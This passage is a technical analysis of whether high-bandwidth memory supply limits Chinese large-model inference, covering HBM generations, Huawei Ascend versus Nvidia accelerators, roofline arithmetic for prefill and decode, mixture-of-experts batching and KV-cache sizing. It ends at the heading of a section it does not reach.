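# High-bandwidth memory supply as the limit on Chinese large-model inference

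## Accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and the two stages of inference

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data far faster than ordinary memory can. Manufacturers build it by stacking dies of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Three companies outside China make nearly all of it, and US export rules have barred its sale to China since December 2024.

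One claim about Chinese AI is that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), more than the supply of processors or electricity, limits how much inference China can run. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, calls HBM supply the binding constraint, for now, on production at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, likewise expect China's small domestic output of HBM to limit the number of advanced chips that Huawei can make. Both statements are about chip production. Estimating from them how much text Chinese models can generate takes several more steps, which depend on what the memory does while a model is running.

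### What an accelerator consists of

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that holds several dies. An accelerator is a package containing one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and their memory. Manufacturers cannot make a logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, as Epoch AI explains, so designers who want more computing power put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same basic layout in Huawei's Ascend 910C, with two identical compute dies sharing eight memory stacks.

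The processor dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon that carries dense copper wiring and does no computing. Each stack usually has eight or more DRAM dies on top of a base die, which handles traffic between the memory and the processor. Vertical electrical connections called through-silicon vias run through the dies and link them.

HBM gets its speed mostly from the number of connections. The figures that Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give for three kinds of memory show this well, because each connection runs at the same rate in all three, 6.4 gigabits per second. A module of DDR5, the standard memory of servers, has 64 data connections:

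64 × 6.4 gigabits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 51 gigabytes per second.

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, so the same calculation gives about 1,638 gigabytes per second, 32 times the 51 of a DDR5 module. A module of LPDDR5, the low-power DRAM used in phones and laptops, also delivers 51. Thousands of wires are practical only because they cross millimetres of interposer, rather than the centimetres of circuit board that separate a processor from a memory module. Short wires also save energy. The HBM4 stack moves about 41 gigabytes per second for each watt, compared with 17 for LPDDR5 and 4 for DDR5.

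HBM is not a cheap way to add space. The HBM4 stack in this comparison holds 48 GB, while the DDR5 module holds 64 GB. Below, *memory bandwidth* means how many bytes an accelerator can read from its memory each second, and *memory capacity* means how many bytes that memory holds.

### Generations of HBM and the firms that make it

Each accelerator needs HBM stacks of a particular generation or better. The table gives the highest figures that Ma and Patterson list for one stack.

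| Generation | Year introduced | Data connections | Bandwidth per stack | Maximum capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 307 GB/s | 8 GB |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 461 GB/s | 24 GB |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 GB/s | 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GB |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GB |

High-volume production of HBM can lag behind its introduction. SK Hynix produced the first HBM in December 2013 but reached high volume only in 2015, according to Grunewald and Akula. The delay was short for HBM4, with Samsung (2026) announcing both mass production and the first commercial shipments on February 12, 2026.

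Products can also exceed the table's figures or fall short of them. The HBM4 row matches the standard published by JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory specifications. That standard allows stacks of 4 to 16 dies and 8 gigabits per second on each connection. Samsung runs its HBM4 at 11.7 gigabits per second and rates it for up to 13, or 3.3 terabytes (TB) per second for a stack. Its capacities start well below the maximum, at 24 to 36 GB, with 48 GB stacks planned (SamMobile, 2026).

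SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States together hold 97% of the world's production of HBM wafers, the silicon discs from which the dies come. Grunewald and Akula, who give that share, also reckon that HBM now accounts for half the cost of producing an AI chip. It has been getting dearer, too. Ma and Patterson find that the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, while a gigabyte of DDR4, an older standard memory, fell to roughly half its 2022 price over a similar period. They put the rise down to the difficulty of making and packaging ever taller stacks. (In 2026 the price of every kind of memory surged.)

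Memory firms make the stacks separately from the logic dies, and a packaging plant later combines the two. A government can therefore block exports of the memory alone, and a buyer can store stacks for years before it has processors to package them with.

### From prompt to answer

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text one token at a time. Suppose a user types "Which river runs through Cairo?" and the model replies "The Nile." If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the prompt has six tokens and the answer has three.

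The model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. They stay fixed during inference, and every token passes through layers of calculations that use them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 GB at one byte each. The memory on the logic dies is far too small to hold them. Lockwood, in reference notes on Huawei's Ascend line, lists 128 megabytes of shared on-chip cache for the Ascend 950, about one five-thousandth of what R1's weights need. So the weights are stored in HBM, spread over several accelerators, and the logic dies fetch them each time they are needed.

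In the first stage, *prefill*, the model passes all six tokens of the prompt through its layers together. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The model compares later tokens with the key to determine how relevant the earlier token is to them, and the value holds the information they draw from it. The accelerator stores these keys and values. After the last layer, the model produces the first token of the answer, "The".

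*Decode* produces the rest. The token "The" goes through all the layers by itself. In each layer, the model computes the token's key and value, adds them to the store, compares the token with the keys of all seven tokens so far, and mixes the matching values into its calculation. The result is the next token, "Nile". Processing "Nile" produces the full stop, and processing the full stop produces a marker that ends the answer. The store of keys and values is called the *KV cache*. Without it, the model would have to recompute the keys and values of the entire conversation for every new token.

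The two stages differ in how much computation the accelerator does each time it reads the weights from memory. In prefill, it read the weights once to process six tokens, and with a real prompt it might process thousands in one pass. In decode, it read them three times to produce two tokens and an end marker, and on each pass it also had to read the KV cache, which had grown slightly since the last one. However much hardware is available, a model of this kind must generate tokens in order, because each one depends on the one before.

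DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the weights belong to blocks called "experts" and each token uses only a few of these blocks. A single token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights, so less data has to be read from memory to process it. All the weights still have to stay in memory, because the next token may use different experts.

Zuo and colleagues measured both stages while running R1 on CloudMatrix384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C accelerators. With about 4,000 tokens of context, each accelerator processed 6,688 tokens per second in prefill and 1,943 in decode. Because of this gap, operators often run the two stages on separate machines. Zuo and colleagues report that DeepSeek has served R1 with groups of 32 Nvidia H800s for prefill and 144 for decode (the H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China).

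When prefill and decode run on separate machines, the prefill machine sends the KV cache to the decode machine. *SPAD* (2025), a design study for specialised inference chips, notes that the prefill machine holds the cache only until it is transferred, whereas the decode machine keeps it until the request is finished. The decode machine also processes many requests together in a *batch*, so that it can read the weights once for all of them, and it must store the cache for every request in the batch. The study's proposed decode chip uses HBM3 for both its bandwidth and its capacity. The study rejects fast on-chip memory as an alternative because of its cost.

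### Huawei's accelerators beside Nvidia's

The next table compares three Huawei accelerators with Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and has become the usual point of comparison, and its B300, from the Blackwell generation. Peak compute is given in PFLOPS (thousand trillion calculations per second) and depends on the number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits per number, and INT8 uses 8-bit whole numbers. A chip can usually do about twice as many calculations per second in a format with half as many bits, if it supports that format.

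| Accelerator | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Peak compute (format) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 0.8 (FP16); about 1.5 (INT8) |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1 (FP8); 2 (FP4) |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1 (FP8); 2 (FP4) |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.99 (FP16); 1.98 (FP8) |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 13.5 (FP4) |

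The 910C's memory figures come from Tom's Hardware and its FP16 rate from TrendForce (2025). Its INT8 rate is calculated from the throughput and efficiency that Zuo and colleagues report. The 950 figures come from Xu's Huawei keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), and from Epoch AI. Nvidia's compute figures and the B300's bandwidth also come from Epoch AI, and the other Nvidia memory figures come from Nvidia's own specifications.

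Some of these are announced figures that the products do not always reach. Huawei sells the 950PR on the Atlas 350 card, which has 112 GB and 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware. The 950DT also comes in a 96 GB version with the same bandwidth. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported that the first cluster built on the 950DT started work in mid-November 2026. Its successor, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB and 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026).

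The two 950s have the same logic but different memory. Huawei aims the PR at prefill and the DT at decode and training, which lets it save scarce HBM for the work that needs it. Xu describes the PR's memory as Huawei's own low-cost HBM. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM in the usual sense, because the memory modules in a purported photograph of the package sit too far from the compute dies. It thinks something close to LPDDR is more likely. If so, the 950PR does not draw on the HBM supply.

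Huawei looks much stronger on bandwidth than on compute. The B300 has 6.75 times the FP4 compute of the 950DT but only twice the memory bandwidth. Against the H100, the 950DT has about half the FP8 compute and slightly more bandwidth. A single 950DT is therefore a respectable chip for decode, but it needs faster memory stacks than the 910C. The 96 GB version has four stacks, so each must deliver about 1 TB/s, more than the table's figure for HBM3. The 910C spreads its 3.2 TB/s over eight stacks of 400 GB/s, which HBM2E can supply. Stockpiles of older memory can therefore be used for the 910C but not the 950DT.

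### The claim in six premises

An input is the *binding limit* on some output if more of that input would raise the output while more of any other would not. To say that HBM is the binding limit on Chinese inference is to assert several separate things:

1. **Memory bandwidth limits decode.** The logic dies can calculate faster than the memory can deliver weights and KV cache, so faster memory yields more tokens and extra arithmetic yields few.
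2. **Memory capacity limits long contexts.** The cache grows with the length of each conversation and with the number of users, and has to fit in memory along with the weights.
3. **China cannot get enough foreign HBM.** Stockpiled and smuggled stacks count here. So does memory that arrives inside finished accelerators, such as the Nvidia H200s that the Trump administration has decided to let China buy.
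4. **China cannot yet make enough of its own.** "Enough" covers quality as well as quantity, given what a 950DT requires of each stack.
5. **Substitutes do not remove the need.** Cheaper memory, smaller caches and better software may all stretch a given supply of HBM. The premise is that they do not stretch it so far that the shortage stops mattering.
6. **No other input runs out first.** Logic dies are the obvious rival. This premise also has a date on it, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's main constraint to start shifting from HBM supply to the performance of each chip by 2028.

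Premises 1 and 2 are two reasons why inference needs HBM, so the claim could still hold if one of them were false, but it depends on all four of the other premises.

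## Why generating tokens depends on memory bandwidth

The first premise is that memory bandwidth limits decode. A chip's speed is limited by how fast it can calculate or how fast its memory can supply data, whichever is slower. Which one is slower depends on the work as well as the chip, so the same accelerator can be limited by arithmetic speed in prefill and by memory bandwidth in decode.

### The roofline model

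*Arithmetic intensity* is the number of calculations a chip does for each byte it reads from memory. It is low when the chip adds up a long list of numbers, because it uses each number once, and high when the chip multiplies two large tables of numbers, because it uses each entry in many products.

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, built a performance model on this ratio, which they called operational intensity. Its rule is:

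attainable speed = the lesser of peak compute and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth).

A chip's maximum speed rises with intensity, the number of calculations done per byte moved from memory, until it reaches the chip's peak compute. Below that level of intensity, work is *memory-bound*, so faster memory speeds it up but extra computing power does not. Above it, work is *compute-bound* and the reverse applies. The crossover is called the *ridge point* and equals peak compute divided by memory bandwidth. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, with 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 TB/s, has a ridge point of 250 calculations per byte. Work that does only two calculations per byte can reach at most 8 trillion calculations a second on it, less than 1% of the peak.

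The rule gives an upper bound, and real software often falls well short of it. *Tools Roofline* (2025), a set of ATPESC training slides from Argonne National Laboratory, states that the rule assumes the chip overlaps reading and calculating perfectly.

Ridge points have also been rising. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) gives Nvidia's ridge point in 16-bit arithmetic as 139 operations per byte on the V100 and 281 on the B200. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's chips grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth grew 17-fold. The same work can therefore be limited by compute on an older chip and by memory bandwidth on a newer one.

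### Where prefill and decode fall on the roofline

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. Take one with D rows and F columns, stored at one byte per weight, and pass B tokens through it together. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 × B × D × F calculations. The chip reads D × F bytes of weights. It also reads and writes the tokens' own numbers, but these add little as long as B is far smaller than D and F, which run to several thousand. Dividing calculations by bytes gives:

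arithmetic intensity ≈ 2 × B calculations per byte.

The size of the matrix has dropped out, and only the number of tokens matters. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has an intensity of nearly 2,000 in prefill, far past the 950DT's ridge point. Decode for a single user has B = 1 and an intensity of 2. (With two-byte weights, both figures halve.)

*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook about running models on Google's TPU chips, follows the same derivation and then tests it. The TPU v5e has a 16-bit ridge point of 240, so the matrix work should become compute-bound at about 240 tokens. The textbook's plot of a layer with roughly 600 million weights fits this well, with the time per step hardly rising up to about 240 tokens and then growing in proportion to the number of tokens.

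The calculation is different for attention, the step in which the model compares new tokens with the stored keys and values of earlier ones. If the chip compares T new tokens with S stored ones, the textbook puts the intensity at S × T ÷ (S + T) in 16-bit numbers. In prefill, S and T both equal the length of the prompt, so the intensity is half that length, which is usually high enough that memory bandwidth is not the limit. In decode, T is 1, so the intensity is about 1 however long the context is. Batching does not raise it, because each request has its own KV cache, whereas all requests in a batch share the weights.

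### A 70-billion-parameter model on two Huawei chips

Consider a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion weights at one byte each. The 70 GB fit in the memory of one accelerator. To produce a token, the chip must read all of them:

70 GB ÷ 4 TB/s = 17.5 milliseconds on the 950DT.

The 950DT can generate at most about 57 tokens a second for one user. The 950PR, with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, takes about 44 milliseconds to read the model's weights for each token, which limits it to 23 tokens a second. Each token also needs 140 billion calculations, but either chip, at 1 PFLOPS, can do these in 0.14 milliseconds. The 950DT's arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

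Serving more users at once fills that idle time. With 32 requests in the batch, the chip still reads the weights only once per step, so total output can rise to about 1,830 tokens a second on the 950DT and about 730 on the 950PR. Output keeps rising with batch size until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, which happens at 17.5 ÷ 0.14 = 125 requests on the 950DT and about 312 on the 950PR. Above about 312 requests, both chips are limited to about 7,100 tokens a second, and the 950DT's faster memory no longer gives it an advantage.

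The same calculation gives widely varying results for other chips, using the 8-bit or 4-bit number format with the highest listed speed on each chip.

| Accelerator (format) | Ridge point, calculations per byte | Batch at which compute becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (FP8) | 250 | 125 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (INT8) | about 470 | about 235 |
| Nvidia H100 (FP8) | 591 | 296 |
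| Huawei Ascend 950PR (FP8) | 625 | 312 |
| Nvidia B300 (FP4) | 1,688 | 422 |

The 950DT has the lowest threshold because it has little computing power relative to its memory bandwidth. Arguments based on Nvidia's chips will therefore overstate the memory limit for the 950DT.

So far the example has left out the KV cache. How To Scale Your Model gives a formula for the time per step that includes it:

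step time = (batch × cache size ÷ bandwidth) + the greater of (arithmetic time) and (weights ÷ bandwidth).

Suppose each request has 8,192 tokens of context at 100 kilobytes per token, figures from one of the textbook's exercises. Each cache then takes up 819 MB, and reading it adds 0.2 milliseconds per token on the 950DT, more than the 0.14 milliseconds the arithmetic takes. However large the batch, output levels off at about 2,900 tokens a second instead of 7,100. At that point, doubling the bandwidth would raise output by 42% and doubling the compute would raise it by 25%, so neither is strictly the binding limit. In practice, the chip would not get that far, because only about 90 such caches fit beside the weights in 144 GB, fewer than the 125 needed. It would therefore spend the whole step waiting for memory.

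### Mixture-of-experts models

The leading Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, sends each token to only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. For a single user, this greatly reduces the amount of weight data read from memory, but much of the saving disappears as the batch grows, because different tokens pick different experts. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) calculates that in a model that picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, 16 tokens activate 82 experts on average if the choices are evenly spread. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 tokens activates 62% of all experts and a batch of 64 activates 95%.

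A large batch therefore makes the accelerators read nearly the whole model at every step, while each expert processes only a small share of the tokens, on average one in 32 for R1. R1's batch has to be 32 times larger to give each expert as much work per byte as a dense layer. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* gives the required batch size as the ridge point times the ratio of all experts to active ones. For one-byte weights, this threshold rises from 125 requests to 4,000 on the 950DT, and from 312 to 10,000 on the 950PR.

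These figures are totals for a whole group of chips. R1's 671 GB of weights need at least five 950DTs at 144 GB each, and operators use many more. With 32 chips, each would hold about 21 GB of weights and could read them in 5.2 milliseconds, and 4,000 requests would come to 125 per chip. Spreading the model over more chips makes each step faster and large batches easier to assemble. It also adds traffic between chips, because every token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts and the results collected.

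That traffic can also become a limit. In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) modelled Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on 64 Nvidia GB200s and found that once the experts are compute-bound, communication takes about nine times as long as the arithmetic. Their calculation counts only one of the three weight matrices in each expert, and including all three would lower the ratio to about three. They also estimate that an expert needs 1,418 tokens to become compute-bound, but they allow a full byte for each 4-bit number, and at half a byte the figure falls to about 434. They say interactive services give each expert a few hundred tokens. Even with both corrections, a mixture-of-experts model that is no longer limited by memory bandwidth may be limited by the network rather than by arithmetic.

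### Whether large batches remove the limit

The main objection to the claim that token generation depends on memory bandwidth is that if operators can fill large enough batches, decode becomes compute-bound and extra bandwidth is wasted. Throughput does level off at large batches, and researchers had often taken this as a sign that compute was saturated.

Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, checked this by recording the chip's activity. They ran four models on an H100 with 64 GB of memory and raised the batch to the largest size that fitted: 512 requests for OPT-1.3B, 256 for OPT-2.7B, 128 for Llama-2-7B and 80 for Llama-2-13B. The prompts had 161 tokens and the answers 338. For OPT-2.7B, going from one request to 256 raised throughput 34-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens a second. Throughput levelled off because of attention. The arithmetic intensity of attention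 stayed between 0.5 and 1 at every batch size, and at the largest batches it used 93% to 96% of the memory bandwidth the chip could deliver. During attention, the processor spent more than half its cycles waiting for data.

This is good evidence against the objection, but only for a particular kind of model. All four models are small and date from 2022 and 2023. They also have large KV caches for their size, because every attention head (one of several units that compare tokens in parallel) keeps its own keys and values. DeepSeek replaced that design with *latent attention*, in which all 128 heads share one compressed record of each earlier token. The chip reads the record once and uses it for every head, which raises the intensity of attention from about 1 to about 100, or 200 with well-tuned software, according to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*. That is close to the 16-bit ridge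 points of current chips, including the 910C at about 250.

R1's compressed cache is also much smaller, at 69 kilobytes per token against 4.5 megabytes for GPT-3, so larger batches fit. In a simulation of 32 B200s with 8,192 tokens of context, R1 could serve 7,360 requests at once and GPT-3 only 124. R1 needed about 9,000 to reach the ridge point, and 8-bit weights would free enough memory for that. The paper concludes that the bottleneck has moved from memory bandwidth to the network and to uneven demand for experts. Most of the results come from the simulator, with checks on a real H100 server, and they describe a service with thousands of simultaneous users and very fast links between chips. For Chinese inference, they are still a more serious challenge to the bandwidth argument than anything in the older models, because R1 is DeepSeek's own design.

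Measurements of the experts themselves seem to support the objection less. *Sieve* (2026) finds that at a batch of 64, almost no expert computations remain memory-bound in Mixtral, an early mixture-of-experts model. In newer models the share is much higher, at 48% in Qwen3, 66% in GPT-OSS and 89% in Qwen3-Next. In *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026), a batch of 821 tokens left most Qwen3 experts with fewer than 200 each, while an A100 needs roughly 256 to 512 to run an expert efficiently. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Efficient MoE Serving in the Memory-Bound Regime* that even with 1,024 tokens in the batch, the ridge points of the H100 and B200 lie between 47% and three times above the intensity that DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B can reach.

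Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment that nearly isolates the cause. Operators often keep spare copies of popular experts and divide the tokens among the copies. On eight A100s running Qwen3-30B, adding 50% more copies left the amount of arithmetic unchanged but made the chips read about 30% more experts per step, and each step took 14% longer. If arithmetic had been the limit, spreading it more evenly should have made each step shorter.

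The measurements support the premise that token generation depends on memory bandwidth, both for small and medium batches of any model and for large batches of models with older forms of attention. The premise is weakest for a DeepSeek-style model with thousands of simultaneous users, especially on a 950DT, which reaches its compute limit at a smaller batch size.

### How much bandwidth decode really uses

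A memory-bound chip need not be using all its bandwidth. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) ran Llama-70B with 8-bit weights on four H100s at a batch of 32, with 16,000 tokens of prompt and 2,000 of output. Decode used 32% of peak memory bandwidth and drew 34% of the chips' rated power, while prefill drew 90%. They were arguing for a chip design of their own, but they say that Nvidia's published benchmarks agree with the bandwidth figure. They found that an H100 reaches full bandwidth only when it reads about a gigabyte at once. When a model is divided over several chips, each chip reads much smaller pieces, and starting each piece of work can take as long as the reading.

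Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured the same effect with one user and models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Nvidia's L4, which has 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth, ran Qwen-2.5-7B at about 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows. An H100 has 11 times the bandwidth but reached only 27%, so it was about four times as fast. Chen then removed most of the delay in launching each operation by recording the whole sequence and replaying it, which sped up the H100 by 26% and the L4 by 3%. Chen used plain PyTorch. Commercial serving software already applies this technique, so the gap between actual speed and the speed bandwidth allows should be smaller in a real service.

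Micron's *llm inference engineering report* describes perhaps the most direct test, which changed the speed of the memory but not the rest of the chip. Raising the memory clock on H100s by 64%, from 1,593 to 2,619 megahertz, raised total throughput by 21% at larger batches. If throughput had depended only on memory speed, it would also have risen by 64%. The result implies that at the lower clock speed, the system spent about 44% of its time on work limited by memory speed. Micron sells HBM, so it had an incentive to look for a large effect.

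Adding HBM bandwidth increases token output less than proportionally, and better software can produce more tokens from the memory already installed.

### Reasoning models and agents

Decode's share of the processing time depends on how long the output is compared with the prompt. In the 70-billion-parameter example on a 950DT, prefill for a 1,000-token prompt takes 0.14 seconds at peak speed. With 32 requests in a batch, each output token takes about 0.55 milliseconds of the chip's time, so decode for a 200-token answer takes 0.11 seconds, a little less than prefill. For a reasoning model that produces 5,000 tokens, including its working, decode takes 2.7 seconds, or 95% of the total. Even without reasoning, decode took at least 95% of the time in Recasens and colleagues' tests, where the answers were about twice as long as the prompts.

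Agent workloads are harder to classify as mainly prefill or mainly decode. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and a command, which adds to decode. A program then runs the command, and the result goes back into the model as new input, which adds to prefill. However, most of the context stays the same from one turn to the next, so operators can keep its KV cache and process only the new part.

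In an agent turn with 20,000 tokens of context, of which 2,000 are new, and 500 tokens of output, prefill takes 0.28 seconds and decode about 0.52, or 65% of the total. Half of decode is spent reading the long cache. If the operator had discarded the cache, prefill would take 2.8 seconds and decode's share would fall to 16%. Agents therefore raise decode's share only where the operator can store the caches, and an agent that reads long files and writes little may not raise it at all.

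### Speculative and multi-token decoding

Decode handles one token per request at a time, which leaves arithmetic capacity idle. *Speculative decoding* uses some of that capacity. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt. The large model keeps the guesses before the first wrong one and adds one token of its own. With a suitable acceptance rule, this does not reduce output quality. *Multi-token prediction* works similarly, but an extra part of the large model makes the guesses.

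Suppose the small model predicts three tokens, and each has a 70% chance of being right if those before it are right. The large model then produces an average of 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 ≈ 2.5 tokens each time the chip reads its weights. On the 950DT, this raises the maximum speed for one user from 57 tokens a second to about 145, not counting the time the small model takes. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* puts the practical gain at up to twice the speed for the same cost. The method also helps with attention, which batching cannot do, because the chip reads each user's cache once for all four tokens.

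Checking guessed tokens takes extra time once the chip has no idle arithmetic capacity. With four tokens to check per request, the 950DT becomes compute-bound at about 31 requests instead of 125. Well beyond 31 requests, speculation lowers total output because the chip does four tokens' worth of arithmetic for every 2.5 tokens it produces. Adiletta and colleagues describe speculation as effective only at small batches. It also helps a 950DT less than a B300, which has much more spare arithmetic capacity.

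Mixture-of-experts models complicate this. In each layer of R1, one token activates 8 of the 256 experts, while four independently routed tokens activate about 30. For a single user, checking the guesses therefore means reading nearly four times as many experts, which removes most of the benefit. *The economics of speculative decoding*, a blog post, calls this the expert tax. A batch of 128 requests already activates about 98% of the experts, so extra tokens add almost no reading, and the batch is still far below the size of about 4,000 at which arithmetic becomes the limit. Speculation should therefore help R1 most at medium batch sizes, where it would do little for a dense model.

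Diffusion models would be a more radical change. They generate a whole block of tokens at once, rather than in order, and refine it over several passes. Ma and Patterson identify them as the only current trend that increases demand for compute but not for memory.

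## Why long contexts use up memory capacity

The second premise is that memory capacity limits how many long requests an accelerator can serve. The model's weights take up the same space however many people use it, while the KV cache grows with every token of every conversation.

### The size of the KV cache

In each layer, the model stores one key and one value per token for each of its *key-value heads*. The length of each key or value is the *head dimension*. Hence:

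bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token then needs:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes.

These dimensions are realistic. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) does the same calculation for Meta's Llama-3-70B, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives an identical figure for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. A token of English text is about four characters long, so the cache is about 80,000 times larger than the text it represents.

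A conversation of 32,768 tokens, or about 25,000 English words, needs 10.7 GB of memory. The Ascend 950DT has 144 GB, and the weights take 70 GB. The remaining 74 GB has room for six such conversations, far below the batch of 125 at which compute would become the limit. An 80 GB H100 could not fit even one alongside the weights. These counts are slightly high because serving software also needs some memory.

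Operators can serve more users per chip by spreading one copy of the weights over several chips. Eight 950DTs have 1,082 GB left after the weights, enough for 100 users, or between 12 and 13 per chip. Adding more chips hardly raises that number, since each chip's 144 GB holds only 13 of these caches even without weights. With a longer context of 131,072 tokens, a single 950DT can serve one user, and at a million tokens one conversation needs 328 GB, more than the memory of two 950DTs.

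### Reading the cache at every step

Because decode reads the whole cache again for each new token, long contexts use bandwidth as well as capacity, as *KVSeal* (2026), a proposal for compressing caches without loss, points out. With six users at 32,768 tokens, the 950DT reads 70 GB of weights and 64 GB of cache at each step:

134 GB ÷ 4 TB/s ≈ 34 milliseconds.

The six users get about 179 tokens a second in total, or 30 each. If their contexts were very short, they would get 343 in total.

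Capacity and bandwidth are both scarce here, but adding more of each has a different effect. Doubling the 950DT's capacity would make room for 20 users and raise output by 57%, but each step would take 71 milliseconds, so each user would wait about twice as long for each token. Doubling the bandwidth would double output without making room for more users. Doubling the number of HBM stacks would double both, and output would more than triple, to about 560 tokens a second, because more users would share each read of the weights.

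### Designs that shrink the cache

The number of key-value heads is the easiest term in the formula to reduce. If the example model had 64 heads that each kept their own keys and values, as in older models, each token would need 2.6 MB, and one user with 32,768 tokens would need 86 GB. The example model has only 8 key-value heads because it uses *grouped-query attention*, which lets several heads share one set of keys and values.

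DeepSeek's latent attention saves much more memory than grouped-query attention because it stores one compressed record per token in each layer. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek put the cache of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as R1, at 70,272 bytes per token. V3 has 61 layers and uses 2 bytes per number, so each record must hold 576 numbers. Llama-3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention, needs 516 kilobytes per token, more than seven times as much.

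Storing each number in fewer bits shrinks the cache further. The next table shows how many users fit in the 74 GB left over after the example model's weights, for different caches and the same model size. The 8-bit and 4-bit rows leave out the scale factors that such formats need, which take up little memory.

| Cache design | Per token | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
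| 64 separate heads, 16-bit | 2.6 MB | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grouped-query, 16-bit | 328 kB | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| Latent, 16-bit | 70 kB | 128 | 32 | 8 |
| Latent, 8-bit | 35 kB | 257 | 64 | 16 |
| Latent, 4-bit | 18 kB | 514 | 128 | 32 |

With V3's cache, the 950DT has room for 32 users at 32,768 tokens instead of six. Output rises nearly fourfold, from 179 tokens a second with grouped-query attention to roughly 680. It would reach about 890 if reading memory were the only limit, but latent attention also does about 200 calculations for each byte of cache. At half the 950DT's FP8 speed, these calculations take about 29 milliseconds per step, while reading the caches takes 18. The chip's arithmetic therefore now limits attention, although memory still limits the work on the weights.

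*Sparse attention* reduces reading and arithmetic, but it saves memory capacity only when combined with some form of compression. The model scores the earlier tokens with a small index and reads the full keys and values of only the most relevant ones. The chip still has to store the keys and values of every token, because the next query may need different ones.

All of these caches still grow in proportion to context length. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) contrasts them with designs in which most layers have a cache that stops growing. Some of these layers keep only a window of recent tokens. Others use *linear attention*, which replaces the list of past tokens with a fixed-size table of numbers and updates it as each token arrives. A few ordinary attention layers remain so the model can look up exact details from far back.

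Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use three linear-attention layers for every ordinary attention layer, which cuts the cache to about a quarter of what it would be with ordinary layers alone. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), using equal numbers of each wastes cache memory, and using seven linear layers for every ordinary one harms recall.

There is some disagreement about whether this reduces quality. The Kwai report, which proposes a rival design, argues that these mixtures handle long contexts less well. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team compared three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model. The version with linear layers beat full attention on eight of nine benchmarks and averaged 53.8% against 49.9%. This shows that linear layers need not make a model worse in general, but it is weak evidence about very long contexts, because the team trained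 these versions on contexts of at most 32,000 tokens and tested general knowledge, mathematics and code.

### Chinese models at a million tokens

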